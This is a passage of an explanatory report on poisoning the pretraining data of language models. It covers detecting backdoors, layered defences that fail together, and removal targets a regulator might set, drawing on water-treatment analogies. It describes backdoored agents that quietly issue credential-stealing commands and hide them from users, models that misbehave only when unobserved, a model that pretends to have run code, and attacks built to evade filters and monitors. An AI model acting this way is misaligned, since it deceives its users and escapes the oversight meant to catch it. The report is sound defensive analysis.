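VaultGemma's guarantee applies to sequences of 1,024 tokens, with ε at most 2 and δ about one in ten billion. If a model had a one-in-a-million chance of acquiring some behaviour by accident, one poisoned sequence could raise that chance to at most about 7.4 in a million, since e² is about 7.4. Each further sequence multiplies the limit by the same factor, so six sequences could raise the chance to about 16%, and with seven the limit exceeds 100% and offers no protection. The poison documents that Souly and colleagues used averaged 1,680 tokens, so a typical one would span at least two sequences, and four would be enough to pass that point.

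The actual protection could be better than the guarantee. The VaultGemma team found no memorised training text in their tests, while every ordinary Gemma model they tested had memorised some. But they did not test for backdoors, and the method deliberately allows a model to learn patterns that many documents support, such as a trigger that appears in 250 documents. The method also greatly reduced performance. VaultGemma scored 11.2% on a test of factual knowledge, compared with 39.8% for an ordinary Gemma model of similar size, and its overall performance resembled that of models from about five years earlier.

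Developers can limit a document's influence more easily by not repeating it. For Olmo 3, this would avoid the loss of up to 0.85 log described earlier, but the developer would have to replace the repeated text with other documents or train on less text.

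## How would a developer detect a poisoned model, and what limits the harm if it does not?

After training, a developer has no direct way to tell whether poison has changed the model. A water operator who can't test for parasites directly monitors an indicator such as turbidity, which works because a failing filter lets ordinary particles through along with the parasites. An equivalent indicator for models would have to change whenever a backdoor was present and be measurable without knowing the trigger.

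Poisoning barely changes the test scores that developers already collect. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, the largest poisoned models averaged 58.5% on standard tests after pretraining, against 58.3% for a clean model. Pallakonda and colleagues gave their credential-stealing agents 18 tests of knowledge, reasoning, coding, tool use and safety. The average scores of their 8-billion-parameter agents stayed within 0.6 points of the original model's. On a test of truthfulness, a poisoned agent and a clean one trained the same way scored within 0.3 points of each other, and the poisoned agents did better on one of the safety tests. These tests all average a model's behaviour over ordinary inputs, and a backdoor barely changes that behaviour. Similarly, a water filter that stopped every particle except *Cryptosporidium* would pass a turbidity check.

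### Reading a sample of the corpus

A developer could instead inspect the training data at random. Suppose a corpus of 260 billion tokens, the largest in the experiments by Souly and colleagues, consists of 260 million documents, and 250 of them are poison. If inspectors read a random fraction f of the documents, then

chance of meeting at least one poison document ≈ 1 − (1 − f)^250

For a 95% chance, f must be about 1.2%, which is 3.1 million documents. At one minute per document, reading them would take 26 people a year. The required fraction depends only on the number of poison documents, so the number of documents to read grows in proportion to the corpus. The Olmo 3 team had 9.7 billion documents after deduplication, and inspectors would have to read more than 115 million of them.

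They would also have to recognise the poison. If they noticed only one poison document in ten, they would need to read 31 million of the 260 million documents. A language model could do the reading, but the uninformed judge in *Phantom Transfer* caught at most 1.2% of a subtle poison. At that rate, it would have to read practically the whole corpus for a 95% chance of catching a single poison document. It also flagged 7.8% of clean examples, so any poison it caught would be mixed in with about 20 million false alarms.

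### Looking for the trigger

The most direct test of a finished model is to try possible triggers until one works. Li, Yang and colleagues (2025) estimate that there are about 30,000^k possible triggers of k tokens, or 27 trillion for three tokens. A tester trying a million a second would need ten months to try every three-token trigger and about 770 million years to try every five-token trigger.

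A scanner from Microsoft narrows the search by getting the candidates from the model itself. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe four steps:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting that normally precedes a user's message and lets it continue, under 510 different settings. Backdoored models often reproduce the examples that planted the backdoor, including the trigger.
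2. It collects the strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It puts each string in front of ordinary prompts and keeps the ten that most resemble a trigger. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the normal one, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It checks whether any of the ten strings drastically changes the model's answers.

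Part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the trigger did so about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It detected 36 of 41 models that repeated a fixed sentence after the trigger, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21% (at the 95% confidence level).

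All 47 backdoors came from fine-tuning, and the scanner would probably do worse on pretraining poison. It depends on the model having memorised the poison, but pretraining may expose a model to each poison document only once, among hundreds of millions of others. The document also need not be in the chat format that the scanner's first step uses to bring out memories. Partial triggers may stop working too, since Souly and colleagues found that clean pretraining after the poison made a model ignore phrases that merely resembled the trigger. Memorisation can be weak even after fine-tuning. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, backdoored a model and looked for leaked poison, but only one of 512 generated texts hinted at the backdoor.

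For the final step, the tester also needs some idea of what to look for. The scanner used one score for fixed sentences and another for insecure code, so other behaviours would need further scores. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss other backdoors, and recommends using it as one of several defences.

Detection rates can also fall when someone else supplies the test models. Bullwinkel and colleagues tested two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, and found lower rates than the original papers reported. On backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B, BAIT detected 77% and ICLScan 42%, compared with 83% for their new scanner. Others have not yet tested the new scanner in a comparable way, so a regulator giving it credit would be wise to discount its results, as the EPA does for bag filters.

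### Signs inside the model

Other methods examine a model's parameters or internal calculations. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) ranks every token in the vocabulary by a statistic calculated from a fine-tuned model's parameters, without running the model. The top-ranked token belonged to the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors tested in two small models. An attacker who trains the model can defeat this ranking by penalising the signal during training. Someone who only posts text on the web could not use that evasion, because they do not control the training procedure.

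Haselhorst and colleagues train a clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal representations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Since these prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, the clean model learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but not its hidden behaviour. They then measure how much the two models differ on a wider set of prompts. The largest differences should appear on prompts related to the trigger, which gives a tester a hint about what the trigger is.

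The researchers ranked 518 groups of prompts this way for eight backdoored models. Some of the backdoors reacted to a subject or situation, others to a fixed string. The rankings scored between 0.40 and 0.91, where 1 means that all the relevant groups come first, in the right order. A random order scored between 0.17 and 0.31. The lowest-scoring ranking was for a fixed string with no natural subject. However, the researchers had deliberately included a few groups close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection of prompts would contain some like them.

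A clean model to compare with is hard to find when the poison is in the pretraining data. Two developers who train on the same Common Crawl snapshots may both take in the same poison, just as two towns that draw from the same river may take in the same contaminant. If both models have the backdoor, comparing them may show no difference.

Probes of a model's internal features are more useful for watching for a known trigger than for discovering a new one. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switched to French or German in response to harmless planted triggers. Certain internal features separated prompts with the trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. But the researchers found those features by comparing the two kinds of prompts, which a developer cannot do without examples of the trigger.

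False alarms become a bigger problem as a scanner looks for more kinds of backdoors. *Can we find whether models have been backdoored* notes that any model contains countless harmless responses that resemble backdoors. For example, if a user writes "Respond Spanish:" before a text, the model answers in Spanish. A general scanner may flag such responses, and somebody has to decide which ones are malicious.

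Suppose a public model library scans 1,000 models, ten of which are backdoored, with a scanner that detects 88% of backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It would flag about nine backdoored models and 50 clean ones. False alarms are less of a problem for a developer checking a single model, because staff can study the suspicious string and what the model does after it.

### Looking for the behaviour

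A developer who can't list the possible triggers can list many of the behaviours that would do the most harm, such as sending out passwords or downloading unknown programs. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, test for a suspected behaviour by teaching it. They fine-tune a copy of the model on open examples of the behaviour but allow only a small fraction of the trainable parameters to change. A model that already has the behaviour hidden somewhere should learn to show it more easily than one that doesn't. They measure this as

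recovery = behaviour score with a fraction of the parameters trained / score with all of them trained

Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models. One model in each pair misbehaved only when told that nobody would review its answers. Ten established ways of prompting a model to show hidden behaviour could not tell the two apart, but limited fine-tuning did so for all five pairs. Fine-tuning also worked on a behaviour that nobody had planted, the tendency of the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B to sometimes pretend it has run code. With 5% of the parameters trained, recovery was 0.64 for this behaviour and 0.00 for two behaviours that a large search had failed to find in the model.

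The examples don't have to match the hidden behaviour exactly; in seven further models, examples on a related topic were enough. But the researchers chose these seven partly because their hidden behaviours were clear, and they did not test the method in a realistic audit. A developer would also need suitable control models or behaviours, since the result depends on how quickly a model without the hidden behaviour learns it. The method is untested on backdoors from pretraining.

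Automated audits start with even less information. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI agent questioned each model and then made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour, and the audit counted as successful if any guess was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of audits with an ordinary chat interface and in 58.0% with the best additional tool, which used another model to write many varied openings for the target to continue. At the 58.0% rate, withholding every model whose hidden behaviour the agent identified would amount to less than 0.4-log removal of bad models.

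With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80% of audits of models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, but the tool helped much less with models that had learned from example conversations. Pretraining poison also consists of documents. However, Sheshadri and colleagues fine-tuned on 40,000 documents per behaviour, a far larger share of the training data than an outsider could expect to contribute to a web corpus. All 56 models had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates do not measure how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model.

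Many of the 14 behaviours also appear in ordinary conversations, unlike a backdoor with a narrow trigger. In Phantom Transfer, direct questions exposed a planted preference in 100% of trials, but they also raised false alarms in 30% of trials on a clean model. The method did much worse when the preference needed a trigger.

Pallakonda and colleagues tried to set off a backdoor without its trigger. They raised the temperature, a setting that makes a model choose unlikely words more often, and gave the model ordinary requests. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned agents issued the hidden command on 2% to 4% of requests, while a clean agent never issued it in 12,000 attempts. At the 2% rate, a tester would need 149 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the command at least once.

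The testers already knew the command and searched for its exact text, whereas a developer would have to recognise an unknown harmful command among the strange outputs that high temperatures produce. A backdoor from pretraining might also leak less often. In *Agentic Backdoors*, poisoned agents issued the planted command on at most 0.06% of requests without the trigger, though the paper did not test higher temperatures. At a rate of 0.06%, a tester would need about 5,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing the command.

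Pallakonda and colleagues also measured how far fine-tuning had moved the parameters. The largest shift in the poisoned agents was 1.5 to 2.2 times the largest shift in a clean agent trained the same way. To make this comparison for a backdoor planted in pretraining, the developer would have to pretrain a second model on data known to be clean, and could then release that model instead.

### Challenge tests with marked documents

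A developer could measure how well the earlier barriers work with a challenge test, in which it publishes harmless marked documents on its own websites and counts how many reach the training corpus. None of the tests above measures this. Searches in December 2026 found no published study that follows marked documents from web pages to a trained model, but researchers have built several of the necessary parts.

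Counting the documents that arrive is the easiest part. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) used a public index that returns the number of exact copies of a text in two open pretraining corpora, in about 30 milliseconds per search. Exact matching misses copies with different punctuation or line breaks, so the count is a minimum. Searches for a 140-word paragraph usually returned zero, while single sentences worked much better. A zero can also mean that the index is not working, so a tester also needs to search for a sentence known to be there. For the same reasons, a developer should mark documents with a short unique sentence and add some marked documents after cleaning to check the count.

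The number of documents determines how much removal a test can prove. Suppose a developer puts 1,000 marked comments on its own pages and the comments fare as well as those in Graf and colleagues' simulation. About 40 would survive text extraction and filtering, a removal of 1.4-log. Chance alone could change the count to anything between about 28 and 52, which would give a result between 1.3-log and 1.6-log. Strong barriers need many more documents, because a test in which nothing gets through proves only this much at the 95% confidence level:

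| Marked documents published | Number found in the corpus | Removal proved |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 0 | 2-log |
| 3,000 | 0 | 3-log |
| 30,000 | 0 | 4-log |

Even 30,000 harmless documents would be a negligible part of a corpus of billions.

The developer must then find out whether the documents that arrive affect the model. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) shows how to control the dose. The researchers planted canaries in fine-tuning sets for models that read images and text. Canaries are unique, harmless items that reveal whether a model has memorised them, and here each one paired a screenshot with an assigned reference code. The researchers varied how many times a canary appeared, but each copy replaced an ordinary example, so each set had 10,000 examples. They also trained models without canaries for comparison.

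A developer would also want to test a harmless backdoor, such as the language switches in *LLM Forensics*, because memorising a code differs from learning a conditional behaviour. The backdoor is safest in a test model that never reaches users. But a small test model could give false reassurance, since Lelle found that a larger model needed fewer poisoned examples.

The choice of stand-in can also make a barrier look more effective than it is. If a developer rewrites web pages before training, the marked sentences will rarely survive word for word, and the index will show almost complete removal. Yet in Graf and colleagues' test, about two thirds of the planted company comparisons survived rewriting. Under the EPA's rule, a filter must not remove the stand-in more easily than it removes the parasite. Applied to training data, that rule would require separate stand-ins for exact strings and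 for claims.

A challenge test cannot show how well a barrier performs against an attack nobody has thought of. Engineers can use plastic microspheres in place of oocysts because they know an oocyst's size, but nobody knows what the next attacker's text will look like. A developer can at most test the worst known attacks and repeat the tests as new attacks appear. AuditBench already tests auditors this way, since its builders know what they hid.

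### What a poisoned agent is allowed to do

If a poisoned model passes every test, the remaining protection comes from limits on what it can do, such as restrictions on an AI agent's permissions. These limits work even if nobody knows the agent has a backdoor, just as the chlorine left in water pipes acts on contamination that nobody has noticed. Similarly, a household filter can still protect one tap after the utility's treatment has failed.

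Matsuoka (2026), in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, argues that the damage from a poisoned model depends on the whole system around it. An agent without write access to protected files cannot delete them, and a model without network access cannot send anything out. Security engineers can give a program only the permissions its task requires, a practice called least privilege. They can also run it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps its commands away from other files and networks. The download that the agents in *Agentic Backdoors* attempted would fail in a sandbox without internet access, regardless of the trigger or how the poison entered the corpus.

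Because developers cannot guarantee clean data, *Agentic Backdoors* recommends these measures, together with lists of approved commands and human confirmation of risky ones. They make an agent less useful, since it cannot look anything up without internet access. They also restrict only actions, so they do not prevent harm from the text of a biased answer or from insecure code, which may do harm long after it has left the sandbox.

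Human confirmation works only if people see what the agent is about to do. Pallakonda and colleagues' agents issued the hidden command alongside the legitimate one at least 95% of the time, and in the standard test their replies never mentioned it. A user who read only the agent's summary would have no reason to object. The researchers also expect users to approve commands automatically after an agent has worked well for a while. A confirmation request should therefore show the command itself and appear rarely enough that people keep reading it.

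Software can check commands that people don't review. Pallakonda and colleagues tested a monitor that screens each command before it runs. It caught every instance of the hidden command and wrongly flagged 1.73% of legitimate commands. But all the malicious commands were the same, so we can't tell from this test how many other kinds of attack it would catch.

The agent must not be able to change these controls. Matsuoka warns that if an agent can alter both the original files and the backups, restoring the system may fail or bring the problem back. Controls outside the agent also matter because every copy of a poisoned model has the same backdoor. In Pallakonda and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was a date, which could activate the backdoor in agents at thousands of organisations on the same day. Matsuoka found no publicly documented case, up to August 2026, of a hidden behaviour causing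 such coordinated destruction, although researchers have demonstrated the separate parts.

### Withdrawing and retraining a model

For a model that users reach over the internet, the closest equivalent of a boil-water order is for the developer to switch to an earlier version. This could be quick, but the earlier version may have been trained on the same poisoned pages, and it may lack abilities that users rely on.

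Withdrawing a model is much less effective when anyone can download its parameters. The developer can delete the original files and publish a warning, but cannot recall the copies. Pallakonda and colleagues note that other people soon repackage released models in compressed versions, which many users run instead of the originals. A warning would have to reach those users too, and some may not know which model theirs is based on.

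The developer's next step depends on how much the investigation has revealed. Microsoft's scanner does not repair a model, so AI News describes discarding a flagged model as the main option. But if the scanner recovers a working trigger, the developer can use a repair method such as NEEDLE, which requires one. The developer can also search the corpus for the trigger and trace the documents that contain it to their source. This search would miss poison like that of Bouaziz and colleagues, which does not contain the trigger.

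If repair fails, the developer can go back to a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, and continue from there without the poison. Poison documents are usually scattered throughout the corpus, so there may be no completely clean checkpoint, but an early one may be clean enough. If 250 poison documents were spread evenly, a checkpoint saved 40% of the way through training would have been exposed to about 100, too few to create a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments. The developer would then have to repeat the other 60% of the training, which would take about four weeks for a model that took 47 days to train, as the larger Olmo 3 model did. With 4,000 poison documents, the model would have been exposed to 100 after only 2.5% of the training, so the developer would have to start almost from the beginning.

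## Does the protection from several barriers add up?

The log removals of several barriers add up only if each barrier works as well on what the earlier ones let through as on untreated material. Suppose an attacker plants 100,000 poison documents, and a developer runs two text filters that each remove 99%, or 2-log. The first filter leaves 1,000 documents. If the second also removes 99% of those, 10 remain, for a total of 4-log. But if half of the 1,000 also get past the second filter, 500 remain, for a total of 2.3-log. Since 250 documents were enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the attack could fail with 10 documents remaining and succeed with 500.

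### How much a small correlation costs

Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give an exact formula for two barriers that face the same inputs:

share that passes both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares that pass each barrier alone, and ρ is the correlation between the barriers' failures. If ρ is 0, the barriers fail independently and the shares multiply. If ρ is 1, the same inputs get past both. The table applies the formula to two strong filters that each let through 1% of the poison and to two weak ones that each let through half.

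| Correlation | Total for two 2-log filters | Total for two 0.3-log filters |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.0-log | 0.60-log |
| 0.01 | 3.7-log | 0.60-log |
| 0.1 | 3.0-log | 0.56-log |
| 0.5 | 2.3-log | 0.43-log |
| 1 | 2.0-log | 0.30-log |

A correlation of only 0.1 lowers the strong pair's combined removal by a full log but barely changes the weak pair's. Independence therefore matters more as barriers improve. Many of today's text filters remove so little poison that their weakness is a bigger problem than their correlation.

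Failures can be correlated even when two filters work in different ways, because some poison is hard for any filter to catch. Suppose half of the poison is gibberish and half is planted claims in ordinary prose. Each of two filters passes 1% of the gibberish and 65% of the claims, roughly as rewriting did in the tests by Graf and colleagues. Each filter then passes 33% of the poison overall. Together they pass 21%, nearly all of it claims, rather than the 11% that multiplying the two averages would give. Water regulators avoid this mistake by crediting each treatment step separately for each organism. If an attacker planted only claims, the two filters together would provide only 0.4-log removal.

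Barriers can also fail at the same time. Even for water, *Frameworks for assessing reliability of multiple, independent barriers in potable water reuse* calls for much more information about how treatment processes fail and how often they reach a given level of performance. A brief failure can let through more contamination than a long period of normal operation. If a software error switched off every filter for one of Olmo 3's 104 Common Crawl snapshots, and the poison were spread evenly among the snapshots, about 1% of the poison would get through. The total removal could then be no more than about 2-log, however well the filters worked on the other snapshots.

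Graf and colleagues measured each cleaning step on the comments that had survived the previous steps, so their total of a 1.4-log reduction for the developer's cleaning does not assume that the steps work independently. But a developer cannot simply add the 1.8-log reduction that TraceGuard achieved on other data, because nobody has tested that filter on poison that survived ordinary cleaning.

### How Walkerton's barriers failed together

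Walkerton, a town of 4,800 people, had chlorinated wells, a daily monitoring routine, laboratory tests, government inspections and a local health authority. In May 2000, none of these stopped contaminated water in time. In *Report of the Walkerton Inquiry*, O'Connor (2002) traced each of these failures.

Well 5 drew its water from fractured bedrock only five to eight metres below the surface, where bacteria from above could reach it quickly. In late April, a farmer spread manure nearby, following accepted good practice. Between 8 and 12 May, 134 millimetres of rain fell. On or shortly after 12 May, a dangerous strain of *E. coli* and another bacterium, *Campylobacter*, entered the water system through the well.

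Provincial guidelines required enough chlorine to leave 0.5 milligrams per litre in the water after 15 minutes. O'Connor found that this residue would have killed substantially more than 99% of the bacteria, but the operators routinely added too little chlorine. The contamination was probably heavy enough to use up even a normally sufficient dose, so someone also had to notice the problem and respond.

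Nobody noticed, because for more than 20 years the staff had skipped the chlorine measurement on most days and recorded made-up figures. They did not measure it at Well 5 on 13, 14 or 15 May. The well also had no automatic monitors for chlorine and turbidity. These would have sounded an alarm, and O'Connor concluded that they would have prevented the outbreak.

On 17 May, a laboratory told the utility's general manager that water samples contained *E. coli*. When the health authority asked about the water on 19 May, the manager said it was "okay". The manager wanted to hide that another well had been running without chlorination, although that well had not caused the contamination. The laboratory did not warn the health authority either. No regulation required private laboratories to report bad results to health officials, even after the province ended its own testing service for municipalities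 in 1996.

On 21 May, the health authority told residents to boil their water, after a hospital laboratory confirmed *E. coli* in a patient. Some residents did not hear the warning that day. O'Connor estimated that a warning two days earlier would have prevented 300 to 400 illnesses. Seven people died and more than 2,300 fell ill. Twenty-seven developed haemolytic uraemic syndrome, a complication that can cause kidney failure.

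O'Connor rejected the provincial government's argument that the utility alone was responsible. The environment ministry had identified Well 5 as vulnerable when it approved the well in the late 1970s, but it never required continuous monitors there. Its three inspections in the 1990s missed both the well's vulnerability and the false records. Budget cuts had made the ministry less likely to discover either problem.

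If five barriers each failed independently on one day in 100, all five would fail on the same day about once in 27 million years. But Walkerton's barriers shared causes of failure. The rain washed in both the bacteria and the organic matter that helped use up the chlorine. The same few people added the chlorine, kept the records and answered the health authority's questions, and they believed the untreated water was safe. An AI developer would create a similar weakness by letting one team build a filter, test it and report the results.

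### An attacker who studies the barriers

The rain in Walkerton happened to overcome several barriers, but an attacker can deliberately look for text that does. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018), which predates the current generation of language models, demonstrated this with filters that remove unusual-looking training examples. None of the existing attacks it tested got past the filters, so it introduced three new ones designed to evade them. These evaded a broad range of filters at the same time, including some that measured unusualness in quite different ways, which shows that filters with different formulas can still share a weakness.

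Water utilities have human opponents too, and a 2018 US law required all but the smallest community systems to assess the risk from malicious acts. Log credits help little against such acts because they describe the removal of organisms that arrive with the source water. Utilities also use locks, guards and alarms to keep people away from the water, but an AI developer cannot keep attackers off the web. Dilution in a large reservoir also helps utilities, but a larger corpus did not weaken the backdoors in the pretraining experiments.

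In other ways, someone who poisons web pages is in a weak position. The attacker that Graf and colleagues describe can run public filtering tools but cannot see the developer's own code, data or model. The attacker must put the text online before the crawl, perhaps long before the developer chooses the filters, and cannot revise the copy in the snapshot afterwards. If the attack fails, the attacker sees months later that the released model lacks the backdoor, but cannot tell whether the crawler, a filter or later training was the reason.

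These obstacles make an attack harder but do not make the barriers independent. Company pipelines resemble the public ones, so text that passes several public pipelines will probably pass many private ones. An attacker who cannot revise a text can also plant many different texts and needs only some of them to survive. At the inclusion probability that Graf and colleagues estimated, getting 250 comments into the corpus would take about 190,000 attempts. An additional 1-log barrier would raise this to 1.9 million if it worked independently of the others, but to only 380,000 if half of the comments that survived them also passed the new barrier.

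A developer could keep one filter secret so that attackers cannot test poisoned data against it. But outsiders could not check that filter either, and utilities get credit for a water barrier through tests that regulators can check.

### Tests of combined defences

Searches in December 2026 found no published measurement of how several purpose-built defences work together against pretraining poison. In *SoK*, Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that fewer than 1% considered all stages of training. Researchers had almost never tested a defence against an attacker who knew about it, and they had tried more than 73% of the defences on MNIST or CIFAR-10, which are collections of small images.

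*Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (2024) selected 48 pairs of defences to test, but none combined two defences against poisoning. The researchers excluded data filtering because earlier work had found it was not robust. They also excluded combining fine-tuning with pruning, because both serve the same purpose.

The closest measurements concern safeguards for models and agents already in use. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested checks that decide whether an agent may carry out an action. The test set included 560 actions that the checks should have blocked. One check used fixed rules to search the action's text for patterns, and the others used language models as judges. The table converts Yang's miss rates to log removal.

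| Pair of checks | Missed by each alone | Expected if independent | Missed by both | Expected removal | Measured removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two language-model judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% | 1.96-log | 1.29-log |
| Fixed rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 1.85-log | 1.90-log |

Both pairs did better than either of their members alone, but only the protection from the rules and the judge fully added up. Using judges from different companies did not help, because their misses were correlated about as strongly. Improving a single check did not necessarily improve the combination. When Yang added rules that cut the rule set's misses by 20%, combinations with three judges caught nothing new, because the judges already caught the actions that the new rules did.

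Yang's test had no attacker who adapted to the checks. An attacker who knew the rules could write an action that none of them matched, so the 1.90-log figure applies only to actions like those in the test. On dangerous commands collected by another team, the rules and judges were less independent, about midway between independence and complete overlap.

Alotaibi and Ahmed did use attackers who knew the defences. They tested seven safeguards against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it should refuse. Under the main attack, a separate model that classifies prompts and answers cut the success rate from 74% to 3%. Another safeguard cut it only to 65%, and the other five had no clear effect. The safeguards' failures were correlated, but no more than chance and the varying difficulty of the requests could explain. Even so, in every comparison precise enough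 to tell, more attacks got through the combined safeguards than estimates based on testing each one separately had predicted. The classifier was also less reliable against a different attack, which got past it 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the search budget.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *DefenseComposer*, found that extra layers can do harm. They studied prompt injections hidden in text that an agent reads. A stack of four defences stopped every attack in a fixed set, but the agent then completed only 5% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 80% without defences. Two of the four defences on their own also stopped every attack and let the agent complete 50% of its tasks. Most of the four-layer stack's failures on ordinary tasks came from interactions between the defences, such as one deleting information that the next one needed.

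A different stack, with only two defences, let 0.4% of the fixed attacks through and preserved nearly all of the agent's usefulness. When Chen and colleagues tailored attacks to each complete stack, the success rate was 8.0% against both the two-layer and the four-layer stack, so the additional layers gave no measurable protection against an informed attacker.

These attackers could test and revise their prompts quickly, which someone who poisons a web crawl cannot do. The results may therefore be too pessimistic for pretraining. But the conflicts between defences could also occur in pretraining. If a developer rewrote pages before searching them for repeated triggers, the rewriting could remove the trigger that would have exposed a document but leave its harmful answer in the corpus. The developer could avoid this by searching first.

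### Which barriers are likely to fail independently?

Water engineers look for steps that depend on the same thing. The National Research Council's *Issues in Potable Reuse* (1998) warns against treating settling and filtration as independent if both rely on coagulation, the earlier step that makes particles clump. This kind of dependence contributed to the Milwaukee outbreak. A deep intake pipe and disinfection, by contrast, are independent barriers to microbes. The council also recommends that a plant still meet its removal target when its most effective barrier fails.

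Text filters often have something in common as well. They may receive pages from the same extraction program, or use language models that miss the same problems. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites evidence that different models' errors become more similar as the models become more capable. If a developer used related models to judge documents, rewrite them and test the result, one well-written false claim might get past all three steps.

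Provenance and limits on an agent's actions are a more promising pair. Provenance checks concern who could have changed a document, and action limits concern what the agent may do, so clever wording alone cannot defeat either. An attacker would have to get poison into a trusted source and also plant a behaviour that does harm through permitted actions. If the two barriers fail independently, their effects multiply:

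chance of harm = chance that poison creates the backdoor × chance that the backdoored agent can do the harm

For example, if provenance checks let one attack in ten create a backdoor and a sandbox fails to contain one backdoored agent in 100, one attack in 1,000 succeeds. These numbers are illustrative, because nobody has measured either barrier well enough to supply real ones. The calculation does not apply to a planted opinion, which can do harm without the agent taking any forbidden action.

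The next table compares this pair with other combinations. The ratings are judgements based on how the barriers work, not measurements.

| Pair | What could defeat both | Likely independence |
|---|---|---|
| Two text classifiers | Text that reads like good, ordinary prose | Low |
| Language-model judge and rewriting by a related model | A claim that both models accept | Low |
| Text filter and clean post-training | Well-written poison for a situation that post-training does not cover | Uncertain |
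| Provenance and action limits | Access to a trusted source, plus harm through permitted actions | High for agents, not applicable to opinions |

A weak but independent barrier can add more protection than a strong one that repeats an existing check. Dung and Mai (2025) make this argument about AI safety methods in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. In the example with two 2-log filters, the second filter adds only 0.3-log if it misses half of the poison that the first one misses. An independent barrier that stopped just 60% of the poison would add 0.4-log.

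Before adding another filter, a developer could check for such overlap by running 10,000 marked test documents through the two 2-log filters. About one should pass both if the filters are independent, and about 50 if half of those that pass the first also pass the second.

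## Where can limits be set, and who could enforce them?

US water law limits contaminants in three ways, through an unenforceable goal, an enforceable maximum or a required treatment technique. A goal is the easiest to apply to poison documents, because a regulator could state one today. An enforceable maximum requires counting the poison documents, which is possible only for poison that someone has already identified. A treatment technique could cover unidentified poison, because a regulator can test a filter without knowing how much poison the corpus contains. The EU and US measures described below set no numerical limits of any of these kinds, so the ones that follow are this analysis's own proposals.

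### Goal, maximum level or treatment technique

Zero poisoned documents is the natural goal, even though the S-shaped curves in the poisoning experiments suggest that a handful may have no effect. Researchers have measured those curves for only a few behaviours. A regulator who set the goal at 50 would have to show that no set of 50 documents can implant a harmful behaviour, which nobody can do yet.

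A limit on the number of poison documents in the finished corpus fails because compliance is too hard to measure. Suppose a law allowed 25 poison documents in a corpus of 9.7 billion, the number of documents the Olmo 3 team had after deduplication. To rule out a violation with 95% confidence, an inspector would have to read a random 11% of the corpus, more than a billion documents, and find no poison. The inspector would also have to be able to recognise any poison document by reading it.

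Known poison is an exception because once investigators have identified a trigger phrase or a hostile website, a simple search can count the matching documents, much as a laboratory can measure bromate. A regulator could then enforce a limit of zero for that phrase or site. The developers of TildeOpen already treat websites that the EU has banned this way. Such a limit would not cover reworded copies or reposts on other sites.

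For unknown poison, a treatment technique would require developers to sort their sources by risk and apply barriers that tests have shown remove enough poison from each source. An inspector would check the test results and operating records instead of the corpus.

### How much removal a rule would require

Suppose attackers plant 100,000 pages in the text that a developer collects, 250 documents are enough to do harm, and the regulator wants a safety factor of ten. Then 25 may remain, and the barriers must together achieve

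required removal = log₁₀(planted documents × safety factor / harmful count) = log₁₀(100,000 × 10 / 250) ≈ 3.6

Based on the simulation by Graf and colleagues, ordinary cleaning removes about 1.4-log of planted comments, which would leave about 4,000 of the 100,000. A filter built to find poison would have to remove the other 2.2-log, and it would need a recall of 99.4% to reduce those 4,000 documents to 25.

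An attack with 100,000 pages would be large but plausible. It would be large compared with the roughly 6,300 comments an attacker would need to post to get 250 through ordinary cleaning. But DFRLab found about 40,000 articles from a single propaganda site in Common Crawl, and Graf and colleagues judge that automated commenting could reach the hundreds of thousands of pages an attacker would have to try.

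The next table changes one assumption at a time. The last column gives how many test documents a filter would have to catch, without a miss, to show with 95% confidence that it achieves the required recall.

| Assumption changed | Total removal needed | Left for the poison filter | Recall needed | Test documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the example above) | 3.6-log | 2.2-log | 99.4% | 470 |
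| Attackers plant 10,000 pages | 2.6-log | 1.2-log | 93.7% | 46 |
| Attackers plant 1 million pages | 4.6-log | 3.2-log | 99.94% | 4,700 |
| 100 documents do harm | 4.0-log | 2.6-log | 99.7% | 1,200 |
| The model reads each poison document seven times | 4.4-log | 3.0-log | 99.91% | 3,300 |
| Harm depends on the amount of text, not the number of documents | 2.1-log | 0.7-log | 79% | 13 |
| The model is multilingual, so there is no language filter | 3.6-log | 2.6-log | 99.7% | 1,200 |
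| The developer replaces discarded pages from the same web | 3.6-log | 3.3-log | 99.95% | 6,600 |

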